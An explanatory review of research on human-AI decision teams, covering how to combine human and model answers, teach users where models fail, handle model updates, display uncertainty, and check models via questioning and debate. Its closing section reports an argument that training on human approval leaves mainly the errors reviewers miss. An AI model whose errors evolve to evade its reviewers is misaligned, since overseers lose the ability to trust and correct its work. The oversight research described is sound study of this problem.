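The best possible combination of a person's answer and a model's output provably stays calibrated for the types of case that the model distinguishes, but generally not for those that only the person distinguishes, because the system receives the person's answer but not the beliefs behind it. Suppose a doctor says "pneumonia" for two equally common types of patient, and is right about 90% of the first type and 60% of the second. A system that receives only the word "pneumonia" would give both types a 75% chance of having it, which is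 too low for the first type and too high for the second.

A common way to combine a person's answer with a model's is to multiply the model's probability for each label by how often the person gives that answer when the label is true. This counts evidence twice if the person and the model rely on the same information. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this double counting can make the result overconfident even when the model's own probabilities are perfect. On distorted photographs, the best-calibrated model never produced the best combined predictions. Better calibration improved the combined predictions when they simulated a person who knew only a patient's age and sex and the location of a skin lesion, while the model saw only the image.

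Delegation avoids this problem because only one member answers each case, so the answer is as calibrated as that member. Choosing who answers is difficult because the system must identify the cases on which the person is better, and it cannot do this if the difference depends on something only the person can see.

Suppose a model is right for 85% of patients, whether or not they look ill. A nurse is right for 95% of those who look ill and 65% of those who don't, and the two groups are equally common. If the system that assigns patients to the nurse or the model uses only medical records, and the records don't distinguish the two groups, it estimates the nurse's accuracy at 80% and sends every patient to the model. Accuracy is then 85%. It would be 90% if the system also had data on which patients look ill, because it could send those patients to the nurse and the rest to the model.

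Calibration alone does not limit counterfactual harm in either combination or delegation. In this example, delegation raises accuracy from the nurse's 80% to 85%, but if the nurse's and the model's errors are independent within each group, it also replaces a right answer with a wrong one for 12% of patients.

### When harm gathers in one group

The most serious objection to these harm limits is that they are themselves averages. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose 100 involve patients with chronic lung disease, and 20 of the 30 lost answers are among them. Harm is then 20% for these patients and about 1% for everyone else, but the reported figure is still 3%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead to such disparities.

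A designer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which gives each group its own guarantee. This requires knowing the groups in advance and having enough cases from each (at least 99 for a 1% limit). No method can guarantee coverage (the chance that the set contains the right answer) for every individual without further assumptions about the data.

Equal guarantees may also fail to produce equal benefits. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes randomised trials on three tasks. People worked alone, with ordinary prediction sets, or with sets that had the same coverage for every group of cases. The researchers measured how much the sets improved people's accuracy on each group, then took the largest difference between groups.

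Ordinary sets helped some groups more than others, and equalizing coverage across groups made the difference larger. To reach the same coverage on harder cases, the system has to show larger sets, which help people less. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalizing set size instead.

This recommendation could increase harm if people must choose from the list, because shorter lists for a harder group omit the right answer more often, and each omission then guarantees an error. People in these trials could choose any answer, so they could recover from a bad list. The trials also measured differences between groups in average gains, which can shrink because the better-served group does worse. A test of group-wise harm limits would need to count how many right answers the support turns into wrong ones in each group.

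### When conditions change

A harm limit can also fail when the patients, equipment or staff change. The system itself can cause such a change. Noorani and colleagues point out that people may learn what the AI is good at and start to propose different lists, so their old answers no longer predict their new ones.

Their 2025 paper includes a version that adjusts the thresholds after every case. If the AI removes a right answer that the person had proposed, it becomes more reluctant to remove proposed answers. If it keeps the right answer, it becomes slightly less reluctant. Over time, the error rate approaches the target ε, whatever happens to the cases or the people. After N cases in which the person proposed the right answer, the difference from the target is at most

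(1 + η × max(ε, 1 − ε)) / (η × N)

where η is the size of each adjustment. With ε = 5% and η = 0.05, the difference is at most 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 such cases.

Noorani and colleagues tested this by changing the level of distortion in the photographs, the length of people's lists and the age of the patients. The adjusted thresholds stayed close to the targets. The researchers report a comparison with fixed thresholds for the photographs, and there the fixed thresholds drifted away from the targets.

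The method requires the right answer after each case, which a hospital may learn weeks later or never. It also controls only the long-run rate. If decision support turns 50 right answers into wrong ones in 1,000 cases, it meets a 5% target even if most of those errors occur in the same week, before the thresholds can adjust.

A hospital could address both problems by running separate adjustments for each group of patients, but the guarantee would be weak for small groups. With the same settings and only 100 cases in a group, the formula allows the AI to remove up to 26% of the right answers people had proposed.

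## Teaching people where a model fails and choosing when to show its advice

People who work with a model gradually form beliefs about when they can rely on it. A doctor might conclude, for example, that a model's predictions are usually right for elderly patients and often wrong for patients with several diseases. Where these beliefs are wrong, the doctor follows bad advice or ignores good advice without realising it.

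People learn from experience where a model fails only if they notice the failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations with chatbots and found that in 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of these users may have noticed and said nothing, but others probably left with a wrong answer and too much trust in the model. When the researchers replaced the original answers with those of three newer models, there were far fewer failures, but most were still invisible.

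### Finding out what to teach

A developer can use data to find a model's weak spots and teach people about them in advance, instead of waiting for people to learn from experience. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes one method. It needs cases with known answers, people's unaided answers to them, and a record of when people chose to use the AI's answer, which shows when they already tend to rely on it.

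1. Convert each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases are close together.
2. Search for a region (a group of neighbouring cases) where a single rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would lead to fewer errors than people's habit.
3. Assume that people now follow this rule, and search for the next region.
4. Have a language model describe each region in words.
5. Teach people the regions with examples.
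6. Optionally, show a reminder whenever a new case falls into one of the regions.

The search maximizes the gain, which is the number of errors people make under their habit minus the number they would make under the rule. Suppose a region contains 40 photographs of roads at night. People mostly ignore the AI there and make 12 errors, while the AI makes 4, so the rule "use the AI" has a gain of 8. A region must also be within size limits, and the same choice must be best for enough of its cases.

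Because the gain is a count of errors, the method favours common problems over rare, serious ones. In the researchers' tests of the search, a region had to contain at least 1% of the cases, so a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases would not get its own lesson, however much harm it did.

To describe a region, the program first gives the language model captions of 15 cases inside it and 5 outside. It then finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and asks for a new description. One region consisted of empty highways at night. The first description left out that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the new description distinguished the highways from busy streets.

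The evidence that the search finds the right regions is weaker. The researchers planted regions where a simulated person or AI was weak and checked whether the search recovered them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 for road photographs, 0.07 for everyday photographs and 0.17 for exam questions. Three older methods scored between 0.01 and 0.11.

### What the lessons achieved

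Before the lessons, people read a card with general facts about the AI, such as its accuracy on different kinds of photograph. In each lesson, they answered an example while seeing the AI's output, then learned whether they and the AI were right. Next, they saw the description of the region, the recommended rule, how accurate people and the AI were in that region, and more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

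Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, supplied suggested answers and short explanations for these questions.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
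| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with reminders | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, reminders only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, the only significant improvement on either task over working with the AI without lessons or reminders. A simpler course, which used regions from an older method and didn't describe them, reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than no lessons, but it was too close to the full lessons' 82.6% to establish that the new regions and descriptions were responsible for the improvement.

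Lessons didn't help people answer the exam questions. Reminders alone added about six seconds per question and seemed to make people do worse, though the decline could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the lessons didn't help because the AI was much better than the people, and because GPT-3.5's explanations often showed when its answers were uncertain.

The published averages combine the cases the AI got right with those it got wrong, so the lessons may not have helped at all when the AI was wrong. If people had improved from 85% to 92% accuracy on the photographs the AI got right and stayed at 48% on the others, their overall accuracy would have risen from about 77% to 83%, which is close to the actual rise. People also used the AI's answer on more of the photographs after the lessons (25.5% rather than 16.5%), which suggests at least part of the gain came from accepting good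 advice.

### Why the lessons failed for a language model

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), the researchers investigated why the exam lessons had failed. One possibility was that GPT-3.5's errors had no pattern to teach. To check this, they sorted questions by subject or skill and calculated two numbers for each group:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all its errors

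error ratio = the model's errors in the group / its right answers in the group

A group is worth teaching if both are high. With an error ratio of 0.5, the model gets one question in three wrong. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, five skills passed this threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger model GPT-4o, only one skill passed, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors. A person who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of the other 88.8%, so teaching patterns may help less as models improve.

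Finding the patterns was harder. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well automatically written descriptions matched the known weak groups. Descriptions from the 2023 method never averaged above 3.25. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better, with averages of up to 4.47.

Stringham and colleagues also argue that team accuracy is a poor test of the lessons, because someone can know that the AI is weak at a subject and still be unable to answer a question about it. They repeated the exam study with 20 people, this time asking them when they would use the AI. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating its failures.

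Some results were again much worse than the average. People's accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Participants seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. The evidence is also limited because the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they saw the same questions before and after the lessons, and there was no group without lessons. In a hospital, knowing that the AI is likely to be wrong helps only if the nurse can then examine the patient or ask someone else.

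### How a better model can make a team worse

Lessons and experience both go out of date when the developer changes the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate program on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting the program on these patients and makes mistakes that the old version would not have caused.

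They tested this with an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Players could accept it, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a guaranteed correct answer and break even. Marvin was right 80% of the time and always failed on objects with specific visible features, such as blue squares, so players could learn when not to accept its recommendation.

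Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. The following calculation for 100 objects shows what could happen to a player who had learned the old failures perfectly and kept the same habit.

| | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New version, no new errors | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New version, all 15 errors new | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |

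With practice, the player could earn $3.40 from either new version. In the experiment, players did better after an update that only removed errors, but worse after one that introduced new errors than with no update, because they had to learn the new pattern. Players saw the result after every object, whereas a doctor may not learn for weeks whether a prediction was right, so learning the new pattern could take much longer in a hospital.

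Bansal and colleagues measure an update by its compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the last row of the table, compatibility is 65 out of 80, or 81%. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was better overall in every test, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. This is probably lower than for a typical update, because the amount of training data increased so much.

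A developer can reduce new errors by adding a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right

With a higher λ, the new version keeps more of the old version's correct answers but may become less accurate overall. In the experiments, the first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, and later ones reduced it more.

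Newer models also introduce such errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates of open-weight language models released over about two years. The new errors weren't limited to questions on which the old model had low confidence, and no single warning sign predicted them across all tasks.

Developers should therefore run the old and new versions on the same cases before release and list the new errors by type, instead of only comparing their accuracy. New errors matter most where users have learned to stop checking. If a hospital's nurses rely on a score for patients after surgery, developers should delay an update that is worse for those patients, even if it is better overall.

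Users also need to be told what changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, which found that people often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, and that even a simple notice can help restore trust after a failure. But a notice that the model "has improved" could encourage people to check its advice less. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how a team's performance drops after an update and recovers as people adjust, so teams need closer monitoring in the first weeks than an annual average provides.

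### Answering before seeing the advice

Some measures don't require knowing where the model fails. One is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they look at the evidence themselves. Delaying the advice has the same aim, but people may not use the delay to think.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews experiments on such measures and concludes that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three of them failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among those less inclined to effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective measures frustrating, which could lead busy staff to enter any answer just to see the AI's.

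In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people puzzles that involved working out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The researchers recorded how answers changed at each step.

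| | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident but not more accurate. Their accuracy was still far below the AI's stated accuracy, so they must have rejected a lot of correct advice. The odds that they adopted a conflicting answer from the AI were 42% lower for each extra point of initial confidence. Such resistance protects people from bad advice when they are right, but it also keeps those who are confidently wrong from accepting good advice.

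Everyone in this study answered before seeing the advice, so it can't show how much difference that made when the AI was right or when it was wrong. The physicians who used CORA, the AI system for skin conditions, also answered first, and when CORA was wrong they still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers. Asking people to answer first therefore leaves much of the harm in place. To measure the effect of answering first, a trial would have to randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the advice, and report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

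### Withholding advice

A system can also hide advice that is likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, a person working alone is right on 80% of cases. With advice, they are right on 97% of the cases the AI gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. Suppose the system can identify 100 cases on which the AI is right only half the time. If the person's rates hold on these cases, they would get about 64 right with the advice and 80 without it.

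| | Errors with advice | Errors without advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (50 cases) | 1.5 | 10 |
| AI wrong (50 cases) | 35 | 10 |
| Total | 36.5 | 20 |

Withholding the advice prevents 25 errors where the AI is wrong and adds 8.5 errors where the AI is right. The break-even point for this person is again an AI accuracy of about 75%. Withholding does not protect this person when the AI is wrong but confident, because the system then shows the advice.

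There is little experimental evidence. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they saw part of its solution than when they saw only the answer. Showing the whole solution worked even better, perhaps because people had more to check. A system that hides its reasoning as well as its answer may therefore remove information that helps people notice mistakes.

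### Showing uncertainty

A less drastic option is to show the advice with the model's uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues tested this with 100 people on the visual puzzles and 80 on logic questions from a law school entrance test, with 20 people per display. They chose ten questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. In the table, wrong advice counts as "corrected" only if the person rejected it and found the right answer.

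| Display | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles: probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
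| Logic: AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the logic questions, probabilities seemed to help people correct wrong advice but also made them follow right advice less often. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was wrong unusually often. If it had been right on 95% of the questions and people had reacted the same way, the probabilities would have lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

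The AI's written explanations improved results in both kinds of case on the logic questions, probably because people could check the argument step by step. On the visual puzzles, the rate of correction was lowest when people saw the explanations. This fits another result *AI Watchdog* reports from five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

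The visual comparison is weak, however. Differences between the displays were not statistically significant, and the explanations came from a different AI than the probabilities, so people also saw different wrong answers. The logic study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the people who failed to correct the AI would have answered correctly on their own.

A model can also express uncertainty in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." make people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depends on the wording. If a model adds such a phrase to every answer, the phrase no longer helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

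Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened on the visual puzzles if the system had used the AI's answer whenever the AI's output clearly favored one answer, and the person's answer otherwise. Overall accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of the AI's errors that were corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the system would have overruled some of people's corrections.

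### Two models, one to agree and one to help

All these measures leave the model unchanged, but a developer can instead train it for the way people will use it. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) assumes that people accept confident advice and solve the other cases themselves. The model's mistakes on those other cases then do no damage, so it can be worth giving up accuracy there to do better where people rely on it. On one artificial dataset, training for the team lowered the model's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's payoff, which accounts for errors and effort, from 0.593 to 0.654. The payoff fell on all four real datasets.

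*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) also accounts for people's trust in the AI. In the paper's model, a confident person always keeps their own answer. An unsure person follows the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on cases where they are confident. An AI that often contradicts people when they are confident therefore loses influence on the cases where they need help.

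In a hypothetical example, a person judges 100 cases. They are confident on 50 and get 45 of those right, and they are unsure on the other 50 and get 25 right.

| AI | Agrees on confident cases | Right on unsure cases | Team right on unsure cases | Team right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to help | 50% | 90% | 35 of 50 | 80 |
| Trained to agree | 100% | 50% | 25 of 50 | 70 |
| Compromise | 80% | 70% | 33 of 50 | 78 |
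| Both models, with perfect switching | 100% | 90% | 45 of 50 | 90 |

One model struggles to achieve both agreement and helpfulness because the two goals can require weighting the same information differently. In a simulation of college admissions, test scores predict success best for applicants whom the committee judges confidently, and school grades predict it best for the others. A single formula has to compromise between favoring test scores and favoring grades. The researchers prove for simple models of this kind that, when the goals conflict, each further gain in agreement reduces helpfulness by a larger amount as the model approaches the best possible agreement.

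The limit applies to models that can't treat the two kinds of case differently. A more flexible model could learn to use scores for one kind and grades for the other, as the pair of models does. The paper's section title "One Model is Not Enough" is therefore too broad.

Ideally, the system would switch between the two models based on the person's confidence, but it can't observe this directly, so it shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. This works almost as well as perfect switching if both models' confidence is accurate and the agreeing model is always the more confident one when the person is confident.

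Amin, Yin and Khanna tested the system on photographs of five kinds of object, which people usually recognise, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. They used simulated people, whose errors and confidence they estimated from 4,644 real judgements of 500 photographs. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time on their own.

| AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
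| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to help | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models with switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The pair produced the best team, but the AI alone was 7.5 points more accurate than that team, so the team didn't achieve complementarity. Part of the improvement may also be unrelated to trust, because the pair was 12.8 points more accurate than the standard model on its own, and the researchers had stopped training early, at about human accuracy. A comparison with two ordinary models, or one larger one, would show how much agreeing with people contributes.

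The assumption about trust also needs testing with real people. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people changed their estimate in 10.7% of cases when the AI had contradicted a strong view of theirs on the previous task without changing their mind, compared with 22.0% otherwise. After adjusting for differences between people, rounds and the advice they saw, the gap was 0.7 percentage points and no longer statistically significant. One contradiction may therefore reduce trust much less than the ensemble assumes.

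### When the confident person is wrong

In the example of 100 cases, the person is confident and wrong on 5. None of the AIs in the table corrects these errors, because the person never changes a confident answer. With the two models, these 5 errors are half of the team's remaining 10. The agreeing model is also trained on people's answers instead of the true ones, so it tends to repeat their mistakes. On a ward, a nurse who was wrongly sure a patient was safe would see a score consistent with that belief, even if the other model had detected the emergency.

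Real people do sometimes give up confident answers. In the puzzle study, the odds of adopting a conflicting answer were about a third as high at a confidence of 5 as at 3. Hiding the disagreement would therefore remove the chance to rescue some of these patients. Agreement might also make the nurse surer and less likely to ask a colleague.

A hospital using such a system would need an exception for serious disagreements. For example, the system could show a warning whenever the helping model predicted an emergency, even if the agreeing model did not. False alarms would reduce trust somewhat, but the exception would protect against errors that the ensemble is otherwise designed to leave uncorrected.

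### A checklist for teams with AI agents

Agents based on language models can plan and carry out tasks as well as give advice, which creates more ways for a team to fail. Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, propose 24 guidelines, from setting up the team to recording what it learned. They address them to the agent, the person working with it, the designer of the team and the organisation. Several correspond to problems that experiments have measured:

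| Pitfall | Guideline | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know where the agent fails | The agent explains its capabilities and limits | Lessons helped with traffic lights but not exam questions (Mozannar and colleagues) |
| People can't judge an answer | Provide sources, signs of uncertainty and ways to give feedback | The best display depended on the task (Cohen and colleagues) |
| An update changes the agent's errors | Allow for system updates and people's changing knowledge | New errors lowered players' earnings (Bansal and colleagues) |
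| The agent seems more competent than it is | Match its perceived competence to its real capabilities | Explanations raised confidence but not accuracy (Cohen and colleagues) |

Other guidelines call for regular audits and for correcting agents that stray from the team's goals. Experts at the workshop that started the project also wanted firm restrictions, such as preventing an agent from making payments or modifying files. These restrictions limit the worst case more directly than advice to be careful, because they don't depend on someone noticing the mistake in time.

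The guidelines came from that workshop of 15 experts and from 481 recommendations in 93 research papers. Ten more experts then imagined how the guidelines might prevent a failure by a coding, legal, travel or health assistant, and rated the guidelines for relevance and clarity. The researchers discarded one expert's responses, apparently because of fatigue. The experts found the guidelines relevant to coding and legal work but had doubts about some of them for travel and health. All 25 experts worked at academic institutions.

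Nobody measured whether teams that follow the guidelines make fewer errors, on average or in their worst cases. The ratings support using the list to think of possible problems, but not to certify a team as safe. Some guidelines could backfire. The experts warned that detailed explanations might increase overreliance, so Yurrita and colleagues changed "provide explanations" to "provide information" for checking the output. One expert thought a database of failures would be very useful but expected people to document them badly. To start testing the checklist, an organisation could plant a few known errors in an agent's work and count how many the team documents.

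## Checking a model that knows more than its human checker

A nurse who doubts an early warning score can examine the patient, but someone who asks a model about a difficult point of contract law may be unable to check its answer, because they can't tell a good legal argument from a bad one. If they know the model is usually right, the obvious choice is to defer to it, accepting its answer every time.

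Deferring to the model gives the team the model's accuracy with no effort from the human, and it is hard to beat on average. But it corrects none of the model's errors, so the team's accuracy is zero on the cases the model gets wrong.

Anyone who checks the model instead will reject some of its wrong answers and some of its right ones. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the checker rejects, and f the share of its right answers that the checker rejects. On questions with two possible answers, where rejecting one means choosing the other, the team's accuracy is

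a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

This is higher than a only if

c / f > a / (1 − a)

Suppose a checker rejects 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The table shows what happens on 1,000 questions.

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected | New errors | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 | 38 | 81.3% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 95% | 20 | 48 | 92.3% |
| 99% | 4 | 50 | 94.5% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but checking beats deferring to the model only with the weakest model. A trial that reported only the team's accuracy would make checking a good model look harmful, even if the checker caught 40% of the errors. A better test is to measure c, the result on the cases the model gets wrong, and weigh it against f, since a checker who rejected everything would catch every error.

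Wrongly rejecting a correct answer does less harm if rejected answers go to an expert. With the 99% model, this checker would send the expert about 54 answers in 1,000, including 4 of the model's 10 errors.

### Questioning the model

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies comparing deference with simple methods of checking. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

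The first study had 192 participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

Participants first answered alone and got 55% right, barely better than guessing. They then questioned the model, spending about seven minutes on a typical question, and answered again. Half of them began this second stage by reading two arguments the model had written, one for each answer.

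After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by deferring. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant. The published figures also make it possible to split the results by whether the model had been right:

| Model's original answer | Questions | People right at the end |
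|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 473 (82%) |
| Wrong | 192 | 72 (38%) |
| All | 768 | about 545 (71%) |

People rejected 38% of the model's wrong answers, fewer than they would have by tossing a coin, and 18% of its right ones. The ratio of these rates was about 2, but it had to be above 3 for people to do better than if they had always accepted the model's answer.

The 38% overstates how well people caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had been wrong in the earlier test. In another 12, people were right for reasons such as selecting the opposite of what they meant. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, in which people drew the model into a contradiction, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working with models that don't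 contradict themselves when they are wrong.

Reading both arguments helped people on the questions the model got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on the questions it got right. If the whole 4-point gap between the groups came from the model's errors, the arguments raised the correction rate for those errors by about 16 points. This is the best result in either study for cases where the model was wrong, but it comes from an unplanned analysis.

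It is also unclear whether the arguments helped people recognise wrong answers or just made them trust the model less. People who read them moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the arguments made people better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In an earlier experiment by Kenton and colleagues, with weak language models as judges, arguments for both sides also helped when the stronger model was wrong, but there they lowered accuracy when it was right.

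### Researching the answer online

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and researched it online for about 20 minutes without using any other AI. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

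| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | about half of 106 | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's research suggestions | about half of 106 | 73% |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% |

The suggestions didn't help. Among the first 67 participants, they made results slightly but significantly worse. Among the other 39, who received $15 for every right answer, they made no clear difference. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

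In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any claim in the answer made people more confident in its conclusion. An answer can contain five true statements about contract law and still reach the wrong verdict, but someone who verifies those statements will feel surer of the verdict. The physicians who used CORA, the AI system for skin conditions, made a similar mistake when they accepted a wrong answer because of a relevant citation.

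Of the ten people who worked without AI, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. Seeing GPT-4's answers may therefore have raised the scores of the weakest researchers and lowered those of the strongest. That would improve the results of the worst-performing users, but it wouldn't help with the cases GPT-4 got wrong. The group without AI was too small to establish this, and its members weren't randomly assigned.

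### When people already know the answer

These results are less encouraging than those of an influential earlier experiment. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model did better on questions from the MMLU benchmark and a reading test called QuALITY than either the model alone or people working alone.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded on MMLU by cross-examining the model, one might expect longer conversations to lead to better answers, not worse ones.

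People could produce this pattern simply by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions, and a person knows the answers to 30%. If what the person knows is unrelated to the model's errors, this strategy scores 30% + 70% × 70% = 79%, better than the model alone, even though nobody evaluated the model's reasoning. The gain disappears once a newer model correctly answers every question that the person can.

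The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. On the reading test, conversation length made no difference, so the gain there needs another explanation.

### Debates with a newer model

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. A newer model might give better explanations, which would help the person checking it, but it might also produce more persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

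*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 and 507 people. Participants first chose between a true and a false statement about a technology they were unlikely to know well, such as supersonic aircraft. In a debate, two copies of Claude argued for opposite statements over three rounds. In the comparison group, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half of the time, and participants could question that copy. Participants then chose again.

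| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with several people's votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both debate results were significant improvements. The comparison with the single adviser is weaker than it looks, because the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. Discussing a debate in small groups added nothing to the gain from reading it.

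The study doesn't compare debate with deferring to a model that is usually right. Claude argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned to it, so someone who always followed the single adviser would have scored 50%. A user would normally ask the model directly, and if it were right 90% of the time, replacing its answers with the judgement of people who are right 58% or 65% of the time would make average accuracy much lower. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges with a modern model had beaten simple consultation, and this study isn't one either. It does add to the evidence that people who start with a wrong belief benefit from seeing both sides.

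A developer could replace the human judge with a weaker model, but the results are mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an experiment that compared four kinds of oversight. Debate worked best, but all four became less successful as the overseen model grew stronger.

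### Errors that training leaves behind

The model's errors may also change in ways that make them harder to catch. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes this argument about AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

The concern is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. Developers train models partly on people's approval, so training discourages errors that reviewers notice but may reward those they miss. The remaining errors are therefore mostly ones that reviewers tend to miss.

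In a hypothetical example, a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes each kind at the rate reviewers catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 18 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 74 (74%) | 9 (35%) |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 26 | 17 |

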